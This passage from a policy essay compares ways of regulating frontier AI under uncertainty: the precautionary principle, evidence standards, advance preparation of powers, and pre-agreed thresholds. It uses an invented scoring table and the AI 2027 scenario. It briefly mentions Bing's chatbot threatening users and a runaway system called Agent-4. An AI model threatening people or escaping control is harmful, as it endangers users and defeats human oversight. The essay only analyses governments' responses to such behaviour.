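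The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the precautionary principle in a 2003 article. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, summarises Sunstein's objection as being that the principle gives no guidance because it overlooks the risks that precautions create. Broughel gives the example of golden rice, which scientists modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years, and people died or went blind for lack of the vitamin. The extra future above applies the same objection to AI by including an authoritarian rival.

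Broughel also warns against "Pascal's mugging". The name comes from a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal an enormous reward for his wallet. However unlikely the mugger is to pay, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet look worthwhile. The policy equivalent is the claim that the slightest reduction in the risk of extinction justifies any sacrifice. In the invented table, if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million, the reporting duty would beat having no rule only if it improved the outcome of a catastrophe by more than about 6.3 million points. Someone who wanted the reporting duty could justify it by valuing human survival at 10 million points, and a larger number would justify the licence or the ban.

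Winter and Bullock accept the logic of this argument but doubt that it favours restrictions. Powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its benefits could be as unlimited as its risks. Restrictions in democracies would also leave authoritarian states free to continue.

Broughel would demand empirical evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. He makes an exception for disasters that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and says it would be reasonable to restrict software that was likely to make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He doesn't say what probability counts as "fairly likely", and much of the disagreement about AI is over that. The charge of Pascal's mugging is convincing when the probability is one in a million but not when it is 5%, since people routinely insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than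 that.

Broughel would also make resilience the default, which means relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with whatever happens. He divides the possible risks from AGI into eight cases and finds resilience clearly better in four and prevention clearly better in none. But in two of those four, AGI is impossible or harmless, and in the other two, no policy can achieve the desired outcome. He leaves both strategies open where the risk is existential and a solution is feasible, so the count is little help in choosing a policy for the worst case.

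### When evidence comes too late

Governor Newsom similarly asked for rules based on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence makes governments neglect certain kinds of risk.

Companies control much of the evidence about harms from AI. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Other harms are hard to measure in a laboratory. A disaster that has never happened leaves no record, and a good record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions, which made engineers more inclined to disregard warnings before it exploded in 1986.

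Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They compare this with recent statements about AI, including a letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047. The comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but honest sceptics ask for evidence too. The evidence against smoking in 1965 was also much stronger than the evidence for an AI catastrophe is now.

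The most useful distinction Casper and colleagues draw is between rules that limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, and rules about how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They argue that uncertainty is a reason to adopt the second kind immediately, because such rules produce the evidence everyone is asking for. For example, the government could have learned of OpenAI's 27 June alert before the attack on Hugging Face only if OpenAI had chosen, or been required, to report it.

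This argument supports the reporting duty much better than the licence. It is also closer to the position of Broughel, whose list of good regulatory practices includes giving people information instead of controlling what they do. Broughel would still want proof that a mandatory report solves a real problem.

### Preparing powers in advance

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy restrictions for now while building the ability to regulate later. Bullock (2026) presents this as an alternative both to leaving AI to the market and to restricting it until developers prove it safe. Governments would collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, help companies guard their weights and hire many more experts. Recruiting staff and setting up secure channels take years, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will probably start too late.

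They would also let agencies update legal definitions, such as the $100 million cost threshold in SB 1047. Within months of the bill's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature could.

The case for preparation depends on its burden being very small. Winter and Bullock say that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send the government an email every few months. In the invented table, if preparation lowers the score by 2 points in each of the first two futures and does as well as the reporting duty in a catastrophe, its scores are 98, 78 and 40. Its expected value is then 88.1, just above the 88 for no rule. If it lowers the first two scores by 3 points each, the expected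 value drops to about 87.2, below the value for no rule. If the government acts in time in only half of catastrophes, preparation is worth it only if it lowers those two scores by about 1 point or less.

Winter and Bullock would accept a much higher cost to taxpayers. They want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation. They argue that a 5% chance of improving the most important transition in history justifies this a thousand times over, even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted. This resembles the reasoning that Broughel warns about. The argument is stronger than Pascal's mugging, because a 5% chance isn't remote and a wasted budget does far less harm than a mistaken ban. But it doesn't include an estimate of how large the improvement would be, and governments have other uses for their money and for their political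 capital, which is even scarcer.

One objection is that officials who receive new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that reports, tests and better hiring are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Because of the risk of abuse, they leave out any expansion of emergency powers, although they acknowledge that the classic AI catastrophes require the executive to act fast.

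That omission matters greatly in the worst case. Suppose the American government learns in September 2027 that a company is running a system like Agent-4, and already has the reports, experts and test results it needs. If no existing law lets it stop the company, it has to ask Congress, which passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. The takeoff in *AI 2027* is over by December. Chilson's hostile prosecutor would have fewer powers to misuse under this plan than under SB 1047, but officials in this scenario would also have fewer powers to respond.

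### Thresholds agreed before the danger

Winter and Bullock mention a possible solution, which is to pass rules that take effect only after a specified event. Developers would face no restriction in a plateau, and the government wouldn't need a new law in a catastrophe. The aim is to score close to 100 in the first future of the invented table, as having no rule does, and close to 50 in the last, as the licence does.

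The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, worked out a version of this in August 2026. A month earlier, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development. IFP proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to safety research, stronger defences or useful applications of existing AI. Under this proposal, AI might still improve faster than it does today.

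IFP makes 23 recommendations for the present. Each has to target serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be cheap or useful even if the risks turn out to be small. It also shouldn't penalise cautious companies and countries or create an agency that someone is likely to misuse. The recommendations include at least $84 million a year for CAISI and a data centre built to show that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing.

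The requirement to be cheap or useful in any case works much like CFG's filter and excludes most measures that help only in a catastrophe. IFP uses the thresholds to let some of them back in. Not everything on the list is safe in every future. The tighter controls IFP wants on exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment could extend the American lead in an arms race, but in CFG's Diplomacy future the US might regret them because they could make an agreement harder to verify, as Marsh feared.

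A threshold also has to be something people can measure in time. METR, for example, could only place Anthropic's speed-up between 1.3 and 3. If the law had required a company to slow down once it reached twice the normal rate, Anthropic and a regulator could reasonably have disagreed about whether Anthropic was below the threshold. The law could settle such disputes by making the company prove that it was below the threshold, but if the uncertainty were large enough, that would bring back the strict precautionary principle.
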